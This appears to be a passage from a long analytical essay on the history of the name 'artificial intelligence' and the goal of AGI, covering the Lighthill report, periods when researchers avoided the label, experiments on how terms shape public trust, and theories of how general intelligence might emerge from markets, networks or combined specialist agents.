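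Willison had also proposed telling people that ChatGPT was "not AGI", which he thought nobody would dispute. That advice was outdated by September 2026, when OpenAI's president was announcing "the AGI era". Willison's first post includes a more cynical explanation from another programmer, Glyph Lefkowitz, who thinks that marketers use "AI" because customers and investors misunderstand it. If Lefkowitz is right, the companies that profit from the confusion will be the last to accept a plainer name.

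### One name for several subjects

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which funded academic research, asked James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence. Lighthill, an outsider to the field, was a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids. The council published his report in 1973 with comments from several researchers. He did not think the name "artificial intelligence" described a single subject.

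Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, in which engineers built machines for specific jobs such as recognising printed characters. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B lay between them and included general-purpose robots and programs that solved puzzles or played games. He called it "building robots" and also a "bridge", because its main justification was that it might connect the other two.

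Lighthill thought categories A and C had often disappointed people but had respectable aims. Engineers could ask whether a machine was useful, and psychologists or biologists could ask whether a computer model had taught them anything about the brain. The justification for category B had to be that it helped both groups, and he did not believe it had.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences after six steps and ten billion after ten. A method that works well with a few toy blocks may therefore be hopeless in a real kitchen. Lighthill observed that the successful programs usually relied on detailed knowledge that people had supplied about one problem, and he saw little sign of a general method. He expected that over the next 25 years the people in category A would join the fields they served, such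 as control engineering, and those in category C would move closer to psychology and the study of the brain, leaving little to hold artificial intelligence together.

McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out AI itself, which McCarthy defined as the study of intellectual mechanisms in their own right. He had prepared this definition for a public debate with Lighthill in 1973. On this view, studying how any machine could plan a journey is AI research, distinct from both engineering for a customer and research on the brain. In a review of Lighthill's report, McCarthy added that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He conceded that the field had a "Look Ma, no hands" disease, in which someone makes a computer do something new and publishes the feat without explaining what it teaches about intelligence.

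Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, joined McCarthy in the debate. His group had built Freddy, a robot with a camera and a gripper that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. Michie defended such robots as experiments in combining sight, planning and movement. Freddy was better evidence than a definition, but a skeptic could fairly ask whether it could handle a real car.

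The disagreement was about whether there are general principles of intelligence to discover. Lighthill's plan would have scattered the only people looking for them if they exist, but if they don't, the name was keeping engineers and brain scientists in a field that did little for either group. Today's language models can translate, solve puzzles and write programs using one general method, which counts against his confidence that the middle category had no future. But he was largely right about the programs he reviewed.

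Mitchell says that the Lighthill report, together with a pessimistic study for the US Department of Defense, led to sharp funding cuts in both countries. In Britain, AI research survived mainly at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. This is the clearest case of lost money in the argument about the name, although the report may not have been the only cause. The historian Jon Agar, who studied the episode in 2020, found that the Science Research Council had given Lighthill some direction beforehand, and that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He would probably have criticized general-purpose robots whatever their builders called them.

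Michie's group had preferred the term "machine intelligence", but this did not protect it. In 1974, a year after the report appeared, Edinburgh set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence, so at least one university still thought the name worth using. But a shared name can make it easier for a critic of one kind of work to damage the rest, because administrators may treat what researchers consider several subjects as a single budget item.

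That risk has probably grown, because the name now covers much more. Rehak uses the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the habit of applying the name to almost anything digital, from table reservation systems to climate models. He cites a 2022 German report on public administration, which found that officials often described projects as AI-based when the projects used conventional software. If those projects fail, people may blame artificial intelligence for faults in conventional software.

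### The case against AGI as the guiding goal

The fullest recent version of the criticism targets AGI, the name that Goertzel and Legg had hoped would restore the field's original ambition. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up AGI as the field's single guiding goal. It is a position paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, so it relies on argument and other people's research. They describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose bad goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

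Of the traps that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe, the Illusion of Consensus has the best evidence. People fall into it when they use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing. Definitions of AGI differ greatly, and the researchers collect them in a table. Two engineers could both say they are working on AGI while one tries to automate office jobs and the other tries to build a machine that learns like a child. They would probably discover the difference quickly if they worked together, but a politician listening to both might not notice it.

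Another trap, Supercharging Bad Science, is that vague goals make weak experiments harder to criticise. If researchers never say what would count as failure, they can present almost any result as progress. One team said its model showed evidence of "imagination" because it could link specific objects with a more general visual context. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a good deal of research on poor experimental practice in machine learning. They offer much less evidence that the goal of AGI makes it worse, since researchers can also run poor tests on narrow systems such as translation programs.

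Under the heading Goal Lottery, they warn that luck or money can determine which goals researchers adopt. One of their examples is neural networks, which most researchers neglected for decades before chips that were good at doing many calculations at once helped revive them in the 2010s. Researchers also chase top scores on popular benchmarks for prizes and prestige, even when the scores are a poor guide to how a system will perform in use. These distortions are real but mostly concern methods and tests. The main example about AGI itself is OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. They object that economic value is too narrow a goal, which is an argument about values.

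In the trap of Normalized Exclusion, a small group chooses goals for everyone else. The paper has strong evidence of harm. Image-recognition software from large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after its discovery. The paper also cites studies in which groups with more varied members or methods solved problems better. But the image software was a narrow product, so its failure cannot show that the pursuit of AGI was responsible. Exclusion is connected to AGI because AGI's builders promise a system for everyone and need so much computing power that few people outside large companies can take part.

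The other two traps rest mainly on argument. Presuming Value-Neutrality means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities to include, as when a test rewards mathematics but ignores kindness. Generality Debt means putting off hard decisions because the system will supposedly be able to do anything. A hospital buying a machine to read X-rays can say how accurate it must be and test it on X-rays. An adequate test of a machine for every purpose is much harder to define. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by "generality", which suggests that many have not yet decided what they want.

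Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and giving outsiders a larger part in choosing them. They also consider the reply that researchers could keep AGI and define it better. A team led by Morris, for example, has proposed levels of AGI, like the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that such efforts might avoid some of the traps. But they think AGI appeals mainly because it promises one unifying vision, which conflicts with their own wish for many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" will attract hype however carefully researchers define them.

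A vague goal can still help people coordinate. Goertzel's meetings brought together researchers who agreed on little except wanting to build general intelligence, and a precise definition might have kept many of them away. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues grant in a footnote that a strong shared goal may be crucial in some circumstances, such as the response to climate change, but they think AI researchers should not assume they need one.

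They still offer a goal in case the field wants one anyway, which is to support and benefit human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI and at least as disputed. They could answer that established methods can show whether a technology helps the patients or customers who use it. But those methods replace the broad goal with a specific question about a particular group of people, and researchers who want to build AGI can also replace their goal with a specific question.

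## What happened when researchers dropped the name and took it up again

If the name "artificial intelligence" slows research, the work should have gone better when researchers stopped using it. Many stopped between the late 1980s and the mid-2000s, and many later took it up again. This is the closest test of the label in the field's history, though nobody planned it as an experiment and much else changed in the same years.

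### Working under other names

In the 1980s nearly every large American company had a group working on artificial intelligence, usually on expert systems. According to Sam Work's dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), which is based on twelve interviews and a history of the field, companies associated the name with hype and poor results by the 1990s. Anyone who wanted to sell them a method that came from AI had to leave the name off.

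Ahuja (2013), in *Man and Machine*, writes that the names that replaced "artificial intelligence" include informatics, knowledge-based systems, cognitive systems and computational intelligence. Ahuja says that researchers chose them partly because they helped to obtain funding, but gives no figures. As support, Ahuja cites a 2005 newspaper article, which reported that computer scientists had avoided the old name "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". The article is decent evidence that the old name embarrassed researchers, but it doesn't show that the new names brought in more money.

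The New York Times article *Behind Artificial Intelligence, a Squadron of Bright Real People* (2005) mainly reported that the field was recovering. Five robots had just completed a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert. The newspaper gave much of the credit to a move from logic and rules to methods based on probability and statistics.

Some of the other names were probably not disguises. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of AI hype, points out that research on practical problems such as speech and image processing continued when "AI" was out of fashion, often without the name. Bender (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that each of these areas has its own conferences and journals. Someone who said in 1995 that she worked on speech recognition might have been hiding an ambition to build a thinking machine, or she might have been describing her job. Other researchers never gave up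 the old name. The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence began in 1969 and have continued through every slump since.

The AI researcher James Hendler attributed the slump of the 1980s to three causes, none of which was the name given to the work (summarised in Wilson, 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). First, the American government had cut funding in the 1970s, and the effect took five to ten years to appear because projects that already had money ran to their end. Second, cheaper hardware upset the established laboratories. Third, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress.

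The last of these causes may have damaged the name. Experts were themselves contributing to the AI effect, which gradually leaves the name meaning whatever doesn't work yet.

A modest name did little to protect research from cuts either. Bender notes that American funding fell sharply after a 1966 report by ALPAC, a committee reviewing machine translation, a field with a plain, descriptive name. Ahuja describes another blow in 1969, when a change in American law pushed the Defense Department's research agency towards projects with a direct military purpose. The agency moved its money from open-ended research to projects such as autonomous tanks. A researcher who renamed an open-ended project would still have had to explain its military use.

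### The Semantic Web

The Semantic Web is a good test case because its leaders had backgrounds in artificial intelligence but seldom used the name. In 2001 James Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, proposed adding labels to web pages that programs could interpret. A person who sees "Dr Patel, Tuesdays 9 to 12" on a clinic's page knows that these are a doctor's hours, but a program needs labels for the doctor and the hours, and a shared vocabulary that defines those labels. Programs called software agents would use the labels to do tasks for people, such as arranging meetings and buying things.

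Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, argue that work on the Semantic Web and software agents was a forgotten wave of AI, and ask whether the term "artificial intelligence" was a curse. They collected sixteen illustrations of the field's history and put them on one scale, from +10 for the height of an AI summer to −10 for the depth of an AI winter. The illustrations usually show the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentions the Semantic Web or software agents. The main subject classification for computer science also puts the Semantic Web under information systems, not artificial intelligence.

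Pitkäranta and Hyvönen take their explanation from a 2024 lecture by Lassila. He suggested that artificial intelligence had a bad reputation at the time, so researchers spoke of "software agents" and "knowledge representation" instead. Lassila was there, so his testimony deserves some weight. But "knowledge representation" was already the name of a branch of AI, so using it would have done little to hide the connection. Nobody has tested the explanation, for example by checking whether the same people used "artificial intelligence" in their papers and grant applications in the 1980s and stopped in the 1990s.

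Pitkäranta and Hyvönen's citation analysis consists mostly of counting search results. In March 2025, Google Scholar returned 3.41 million results for "Semantic Web", 5.47 million for "machine learning" and 7.25 million for "artificial intelligence". They warn that these numbers are only indicative, since a document may contain the words by chance. The problem is large, since a loose search for "software agent" peaked at about 413,000 results around 2010, while the exact phrase "software agents" peaked at about 5,230.

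Google Scholar searches for the exact phrase do show a boom, from 463 results for 1990 to 1994 to 15,700 for 2000 to 2004. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen treat their counts as evidence of a surge in both publications and funding, but the counts do not measure funding. They also do not show whether researchers took up the subject because of its name, because the web was new and growing quickly, or because Berners-Lee was behind it.

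The new names may have helped recruitment, but they did not make the agents work. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen blame the failure on competing technologies, the complexity of the logic and the agents' poor grasp of ordinary language. The logic also suited companies badly. If an airline's database lists no Sunday flight to Oslo, its staff conclude that there isn't one. A program that followed the Semantic Web's rules couldn't conclude this, because the flight might be listed elsewhere. It also couldn't assume that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" were different passengers. These precautions are sensible on the web, where no page is complete, but they are a nuisance in a booking system. Parts of the project survive in the large networks of linked facts that Google and other companies use in search.

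The new names did not prevent hype, either. In a 1996 survey of software agents, Hyacinth Nwana warned that any information-based organisation that failed to invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later Nwana co-wrote an article admitting that expectations had been too high. Critics of the name "artificial intelligence" blame it for the same cycle of promise and disappointment, but this field had largely stopped using the name.

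### Neural networks become deep learning

Neural network research slumped and recovered twice, so its history is a better test of whether the name or the results changed first.

Ahuja recounts that when Nils Nilsson, later a leading AI researcher, was applying for a job in 1961, a colleague warned him that work on neural networks was "premature" and could harm his reputation. By the end of the decade, most computer scientists had abandoned neural networks for programs based on symbols and logic. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report that in the early 1980s Geoffrey Hinton, who would become the best-known researcher in the area, and some of his colleagues avoided the term "neural networks" because it was controversial among AI researchers.

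The name recovered within a few years. Work cites a historian's estimate that publications on neural networks increased tenfold between 1980 and 1990, by which time almost everyone in computer research had heard of "neural nets". Specialists had avoided the phrase at the start of the decade, but by the end it was attracting newcomers. The work itself had changed, and researchers now had better ways to train the networks. The most important of these was backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each of a network's settings to reduce its errors. In his interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*, Hinton says that people had expected too much of backpropagation, and that in the 1980s it "didn't actually do things as great as they hoped".

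Neural networks then fell out of favour again. In *Machine Learning*, a series of recorded interviews, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell places this slump in the 1990s and early 2000s and says that it happened within machine learning. The slump is therefore hard to blame on the words "artificial intelligence", because these researchers already worked under another name. Hinton gave a simpler reason when he told Galanos (2024), in an interview about the history of AI at Edinburgh, that for a long time the networks "didn't work very well", and that now they do.

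The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funded Hinton, also changed the titles of its programmes. In 1983 it started one called AI, Robotics & Society. According to CIFAR's short biography *Geoffrey Hinton*, he directed another, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, from 2004 to 2013. CIFAR now calls the programme it launched in 2004 Learning in Machines & Brains.

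The 2004 title left out "AI", which had been acceptable in 1983, perhaps because the name had become embarrassing. But the title included "neural" when many machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, so it may simply have described a programme about both brains and machines. The organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems, a conference that began in 1987, also kept "neural" in its name through the slump. By the mid-2010s *The Economist* was calling the conference "the Davos of AI".

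Some people call "deep learning" a rebranding of neural networks. They have a point, but the new name also describes a technical change, because "deep" refers to networks with many layers. Such networks became practical with faster chips and large collections of data from the web. The name, the data and the chips all became common at about the same time, so even a student who joined the field in 2013 might not know which of them had attracted her.

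### The old name returns, and bolder ones spread

In a 2008 letter to readers of a computing journal, Hendler noted that companies had begun to warm to the name "AI" again, but he warned that another AI winter might come in the 2010s. The great successes of deep learning were still a few years away, so the name's recovery did not depend entirely on them. The robots in the Nevada desert and the steady improvement of statistical methods had already given people some reason to think better of the name.

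Companies spent larger sums on AI after 2012. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013 and, a year later, bought DeepMind for somewhere between $400 million and $600 million. Facebook, Twitter, Intel and others also bought AI companies. By then researchers had a reason to prefer the name "artificial intelligence", which they had once avoided. Hawley describes a ladder of public excitement with "statistics" at the bottom, "machine learning" higher up and "artificial intelligence" at the top. He says some researchers adopted the last term reluctantly.

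Bender thinks McCarthy's phrase was a marketing term from the beginning, so she sees this as a return to its original use. She objects that using one name for chess programs, face matching and protein research makes it look as if a single machine can do everything, when people built each system for its own purpose. Her description fits those examples well but fits today's language models less well, because one model can do many kinds of work.

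AGI followed a similar course. Researchers whom Goertzel met in 2006 had hidden their interest in it, but by September 2026 both OpenAI's president and President Trump were using the grander names in public. Most of the industry adopted those names after it had the money and the results. DeepMind and OpenAI are important exceptions. They announced general intelligence as their goal when they had few results to show, though their investors were backing more than a name.

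### Experiments on the words themselves

Unlike historical evidence, an experiment can isolate the effect of a name. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) asked people the same questions about computer systems and varied only the system's name.

In their first study, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "computer program" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated how complex, familiar and humanlike the system seemed, among other qualities. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18% in how capable it seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed. People thought "artificial intelligence" more humanlike than most of the alternatives and more capable than "machine learning". Researchers who switched to "machine learning" in the 1990s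 may therefore have made their work sound less powerful as well as less fanciful.

But the effect disappeared when Langer and colleagues asked about specific jobs. Participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, including predicting the weather, reading X-rays and diagnosing mental illness. On a five-point scale, the average difference between "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" was about 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. The task mattered much more than the name. People trusted machines to predict the weather and preferred humans to diagnose mental illness, whatever the machine was called. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led participants to treat all the machines as the same.

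For the second study, the researchers recruited 622 people and told them about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check in a factory. In the other, it judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers called the system an "algorithm", a "robot", "artificial intelligence" or one of three other terms, and for comparison some participants read about a human manager instead. Participants rated their trust in the decision and its fairness to Chris from 1 to 7.

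Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" or a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence", and they thought the algorithm and the statistical model fairer too. But the best name depended on the task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any machine for judging Chris's calls and the worst for assigning his work. Answers to a longer questionnaire about the justice of the procedure showed no effect of the name.

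Langer and colleagues think that differences in wording could explain why earlier studies disagreed. In one study, people preferred a human manager to an "algorithm" for hiring, while in another they preferred "AI technology" to a human for a similar task. This explanation is doubtful because "algorithm" did better than "artificial intelligence" in their own experiment. Differences between the situations in the two earlier studies could easily have mattered more than the wording.

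If funders react as these participants did, a foundation that wants to support something powerful might be drawn to "artificial intelligence", while a hospital that wants something fair might prefer "algorithm". But the participants were members of the public, mostly British, who answered before ChatGPT made the subject familiar and had little to go on except the name. A committee that reads a twenty-page proposal, with a budget and the applicant's record, has much better information, so the name probably influences it less. The experiment also did not test whether researchers do better or worse work under one name than another.

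### Separating the name from the data

There seems to be no sound study of whether calling a project "artificial intelligence" brings it more money. The closest evidence that Work cites is a survey of about 700 neural-network researchers, published in 1990, which asked what drew them to the subject. Those who arrived before the excitement of the 1980s were more likely to mention its intellectual appeal. Those who arrived during it gave more weight to recent successes, other people's good opinion and the availability of funding. Fashion evidently affects who joins a field, but a fashionable subject usually has money, results and a popular name together, and the survey did not separate their effects.

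The same problem affects the whole period. Computers became much faster between 1990 and 2010, and the web supplied far more data. Hawley repeats a common remark among specialists that the successful new systems used essentially the same statistical techniques as before but learned from much more data. One researcher whom Work interviewed said that some machine-learning research was possible only in companies, because universities could not match their data and computers.

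The progress researchers made under other names fits both the view that the old name does harm and the view that it helps. Critics of the name can say that researchers made progress once they stopped promising to build minds. Its defenders can say that faster computers and more data would have produced the same progress anyway, perhaps sooner if more people had kept the original goal in view. The evidence does count against the strongest versions of the criticism, because neural networks recovered in the 1980s without being renamed, and software agents attracted hype even though researchers didn't use the old name for them.

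Researchers could fairly easily test the label's effect on funding directly by sending the same proposal to 400 experienced reviewers, with "artificial intelligence" in the title for half of them and "statistical learning" for the rest. If 80 reviewers in one half and 60 in the other recommended funding, the name would explain the difference between recommendation rates of 40% and 30%, because the proposal's methods, budget and computers would be identical. A similar experiment could offer doctoral students the same project under different names and count the applications.

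The effect on progress would be harder to measure. One approach is to compare laboratories that changed their name with laboratories that did not, where both work on the same problem with similar data and computers. Suppose a laboratory that dropped "artificial intelligence" cut its errors in speech recognition from 30% to 18%, while a similar laboratory that kept the name cut its errors from 30% to 20%. Better data and computers should have helped both, so at most about two points of the first laboratory's 12-point improvement could be due to the name. A convincing study would need many such pairs, because one laboratory might have hired a better programmer. Researchers would also need to know why the laboratories changed their names. If the ambitious ones were quicker to follow fashion, they might have improved faster anyway.

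President Trump's order makes such a study possible, because federal law applies the new name to the same systems as the old one. A federal programme might therefore change its title but keep the same rules and budget. If applications then rose more than in similar programmes that still used "artificial intelligence", such as California's, the new name would be a plausible cause, provided that nothing else had made federal money more attractive.

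## The case that general intelligence would come from other fields

People who expect general machine intelligence to come from other fields disagree about how it would happen. Some think solving a practical problem, such as choosing which shares to buy, could require a program to learn about almost everything. Others expect general intelligence to arise once people connect enough limited systems. A few think AI researchers lack an idea that philosophers or neuroscientists are more likely to supply.

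### Problems that demand broad knowledge

In *The Awakening Marketplace*, Tim Tyler, who writes about the future of machine intelligence, asks which "driving problem" is most likely to produce the first intelligent machine. A driving problem is a practical task whose demands might push a system towards general intelligence.

One candidate is web search. A search company has a lot of hardware and training data, and it has to search intelligently to keep its customers. Researchers at Google later invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another candidate is national security, since governments analyse the world's data on enormous computers, employ very able people and work in secret. Tyler's favourite is the stock market, where people and programs compete to decide how the world's money should be invested. He expected programs to take over more and more of the trading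 until the market became an intelligent machine spread across many countries.

Annalee Newitz made a longer list in Gizmodo's *The Unexpected Places Where Artificial Intelligence Will Emerge*, taking much of the reasoning from novels and television. The list includes spam filters, which have to read messages and recognize disguised words such as "V!@gra", and recommendation engines, which have to work out what people want, as infants do. It includes military robots because the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal thinks that humanlike intelligence depends on having a body. It also includes space probes because a signal from Mars can take about 20 minutes to reach Earth, so a rover on rough ground must keep its balance without help.

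Spam filtering is a more plausible route to general intelligence than it sounds, because spammers respond to every improvement and a perfect filter would have to understand anything that one person might write to another. But nobody needs a perfect filter. If a million people receive the same message within an hour, a program can block it without understanding it. A recommendation engine can likewise suggest stoves to people who buy tents, because customers often buy both, without any information about what either is for. Companies can therefore profit from both products without developing general intelligence, even though perfect versions might require it.

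### Why a trading program might need to know everything

Tyler preferred trading because it is a broad problem and because traders never stop competing. Suppose a program can buy shares in any listed company, and a battery maker announces a cell that charges a car in five minutes. The program would need some chemistry to judge whether the claim is plausible, and some engineering to judge whether the company can make a million cells. It would also need patent law to check whether a rival owns the design, and some psychology to judge whether the chief executive is exaggerating. News of a drug trial or a bad olive harvest would require knowledge of other fields.

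Companies do business in almost every area of human activity, so almost any kind of knowledge could help an investor. Competition also keeps raising the amount a trading program needs to know. If its rivals learn more about batteries, they will buy the right shares sooner and its profits will fall. There is therefore always some reason for a trading program to learn about more subjects, whereas a chess program never needs to know about anything but chess.

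Tyler thought this route would be well funded, and gave the example of James Simons, who earned an estimated $2.8 billion in 2007 by using computers to trade. But Simons is also a reason to doubt the argument, because he made his fortune without a generally intelligent machine. A program can profit from small regularities in prices without knowing what any company makes. If it wins $100 on 51% of its trades and loses $100 on the rest, it will make about $20,000 before costs over 10,000 trades. Owners who want more can look for another regularity or buy faster computers, and either may be cheaper than teaching the program an unrelated subject such as chemistry.

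The program would also find it hard to learn chemistry from its profits. If it bought the battery maker's shares and they fell, it couldn't tell from the loss alone whether the new cell was a failure or interest rates had risen. It would learn much faster from chemistry textbooks, but those would also help a program that didn't trade shares.

Even a program with very broad knowledge might be able to do only one job. *Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer Eric Drexler (2019), gives the example of a translator that could benefit from a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, yet use it only to translate text. Similarly, a program might know enough chemistry to value a battery company without being able to design a battery. However, a program that can reliably tell good designs from bad ones could check thousands of random designs until it found a good one, which makes this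 reply weaker than it looks.

Practical problems can also lead people away from general intelligence. In 1983 the computer scientist Danny Hillis founded Thinking Machines to build a machine that could think. The company's computers had many processors working at once, somewhat as a brain does. It spent the next ten years building some of the world's fastest computers, and Hillis (1996), in *Something That Goes Beyond Ourselves*, admitted that "we were so distracted with all this scientific computing" that the thinking machine had made much less progress.

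Tyler also considered adding a "super-programmer" to his list, but decided that programming was only an implementation detail, since programs still have to do something. This now looks like a mistake, because many companies would pay to have a large program moved quickly from one programming language to another, whatever the program did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI run that did this for a 500,000-line program in under two weeks.

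If Tyler is right about the market, traders should develop the most general systems and make more money with each gain in generality. General intelligence would then be an unintended by-product of their efforts to get rich. In his other two scenarios, a search company or a government could deliberately build an intelligent machine with the hardware and data it already had. In those cases, only the hardware and data would be by-products of other work.

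### Networks that wake up

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought intelligence might emerge from computer networks even if nobody gave them a particularly hard problem. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. People might build an intelligent computer, improve the human brain by biological means, or link people to computers so closely that the combination was superhuman. Large networks, together with their users, might also "wake up". Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

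Vinge thought that people who worked on networks and interfaces mostly did not recognise where their work might lead. He singled out the internet, which was then growing faster than anything else on his list of promising projects. His evidence was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups where computer administrators asked one another for help. He believed that the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet's "group mind".

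This is decent evidence that connecting people helps them solve problems, but the administrators were already intelligent. If a million people and their computers design a better aircraft than any one person could, the computers need not have contributed any general intelligence. Vinge also expected the decisive moment to surprise researchers, and imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Their success would surprise these researchers, but they would still have been trying to build intelligent machines.

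Scientific American's *Is AI Dangerous?* discusses whether a machine intelligence could emerge from the internet. It raises the objection that expecting this is like throwing spare parts into a box and hoping for a bicycle. It answers that the internet is not a random heap, because it contains more and more programs that look for patterns and exchange data with billions of devices.

The internet's parts are sophisticated, but that does not explain why they would work together as a mind. Engineers improve a routing program by making internet traffic faster, and a shoe-recommendation program by making it sell more shoes. Neither change has to make the whole internet better at thinking. Brains developed differently, because animals that thought badly tended to leave fewer offspring.

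If a network could become intelligent in the way Vinge suggested, its abilities should become more general as people added connections, even if nobody improved the individual programs. This would be an unintended by-product, since the people who built the network would have wanted only to communicate, sell things or look things up.

In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, Hillis (1988) had already considered this kind of emergence, in which a whole shows organised behaviour that its parts lack, as a snowflake does. He called the idea "seductive" because people could use it to build intelligence without first understanding it. But the idea gives them no guidance on what to build.

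He thought that a little understanding might be enough, and gave the example of flowing water. Physicists can simulate a fluid with billions of identical particles that move across a grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but whirlpools still form in the simulation as long as the collisions conserve energy and the number of particles. The physicists didn't have to program the whirlpools, but they did have to know what to conserve, and nobody knows the equivalent for thought.

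Hillis also estimated how much memory an intelligent machine would need. Experiments suggested that people commit fewer than 100 bits a second to long-term memory, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 100 bits a second, 16 hours a day, a person would store about 42 billion bits in 20 years. People actually learn much more slowly, so Hillis guessed one billion bits, give or take a factor of 100. One billion bits is 125 megabytes, and even 100 times as much would fit on a modern phone. If he was roughly right, the internet has had more than enough storage for decades, so a network needs more than size to become intelligent.

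He himself guessed that an emergent system would provide only a base for intelligence. People would then have to "inoculate" it with human knowledge, much as they teach a child. Today's language models, which learn from human writing, are closer to this than to a network that becomes intelligent by itself.

By 1996 Hillis thought that engineering a mind piece by piece would take 300 years, so he was trying to evolve one. He had already evolved programs that put words in alphabetical order. The computer generated millions of random sequences of instructions, kept the 10% that sorted best, combined them in pairs, added a few random changes and repeated. After many generations it produced programs that sorted more efficiently than any he could have written, and he could not explain how they worked. This is good evidence that people can create an ability they do not understand. But Hillis had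 chosen sorting in advance and scored every program on it, so it was the goal of the work rather than a by-product.

### How many limited services could become general

Drexler gives a clearer account of how limited systems might add up to general intelligence. He starts with services, systems that each do a particular job, such as translating a document or recognising a face. He assumes that advances in AI will make it possible to automate every human task, bit by bit. Developing AI also consists of human tasks, such as interpreting a customer's request, suggesting a design, and building and testing the system. So AI will eventually automate these too, and one of the available services will be creating new ones.

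Suppose an auctioneer wants a program that can value antique clocks, and no such program exists. The auctioneer would describe the job to the development service, which would collect records of past sales, train a new system on them and test it. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides, says, "Automated service development is general intelligence".

An important objection to any collection of narrow programs is that it might have a thousand skills and still be unable to learn another. Drexler's model answers this objection because the development service learns the new skills, so the clock program does not need to change.

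But Drexler's first assumption includes most of what a skeptic would dispute. If AI can automate every human task, it can automate research. The difficult question is whether developers can get that far with narrow services alone. A service that could build whatever any customer described would have to understand clocks, customers and programming, and it might be as hard to build as the single general machine he wants to avoid.

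Drexler would answer that nobody has to build general intelligence all at once. He mentioned programs from 2017 that searched for better neural network designs, and argued that even partial automation speeds up further research. He accepted that people still had to tell such programs where to search, and expected that to remain true for some time.

Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler still thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". His model resembles how companies sell AI, as a large range of services, but a single language model can now supply much of that range.

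His model predicts that very capable services will appear before any single machine that can do everything. General intelligence would be an unintended by-product for a company that sells translations. It would be much less of an accident for the people automating AI research, because the model works only if they make their tools steadily more general.

### Patchwork AGI

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, develops Drexler's idea into the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, general intelligence may first appear in a group of AI agents that can search the web or run code but are not generally intelligent by themselves.

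The argument begins with the uneven abilities of existing systems. Developers add to the unevenness by giving agents tools and instructions for particular kinds of work, which often weakens their other abilities. Businesses usually buy the cheapest agent that is good enough, so there is a market for many specialists. Shared rules for exchanging messages, called protocols, let these specialists find one another and pass on work.

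Tomašev and colleagues describe how four agents could write a financial report together. Agent A asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. If networks of agents learned to divide up enough other jobs this way, they could eventually do most of the intellectual work people do.

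This might happen gradually as agents acquired new skills, or suddenly if someone introduced a better orchestrator, a program that decides which agent does what. It might also happen without an orchestrator if agents could buy help from one another. Tomašev and colleagues think the timing depends partly on the cost of connecting agents. A company will not spend $10,000 connecting an agent that saves it $8,000, but if the cost falls to $100, it may connect dozens.

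The evidence so far is mainly economic reasoning and comparisons with human groups. A research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone, and a market can combine more information than any single trader has. AI agents might cooperate better than people because they can exchange information very quickly. Tomašev and colleagues say that their proposals concern a future network, not today's agents.

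In *The gathering swarm*, a 2025 article on a blog for Bank of England staff, Mohammed Gharbawi makes a similar case. He compares groups of agents to ant colonies and to brains, in which no single neuron is intelligent. He also mentions systems that coordinate traffic lights, and AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the computer game *StarCraft II*. But he concedes that his examples lack the agency and intentions that general intelligence requires. AlphaStar is an especially weak example. DeepMind trained it by making many versions play against one another, but the result could play only *StarCraft II*, as DeepMind had intended.

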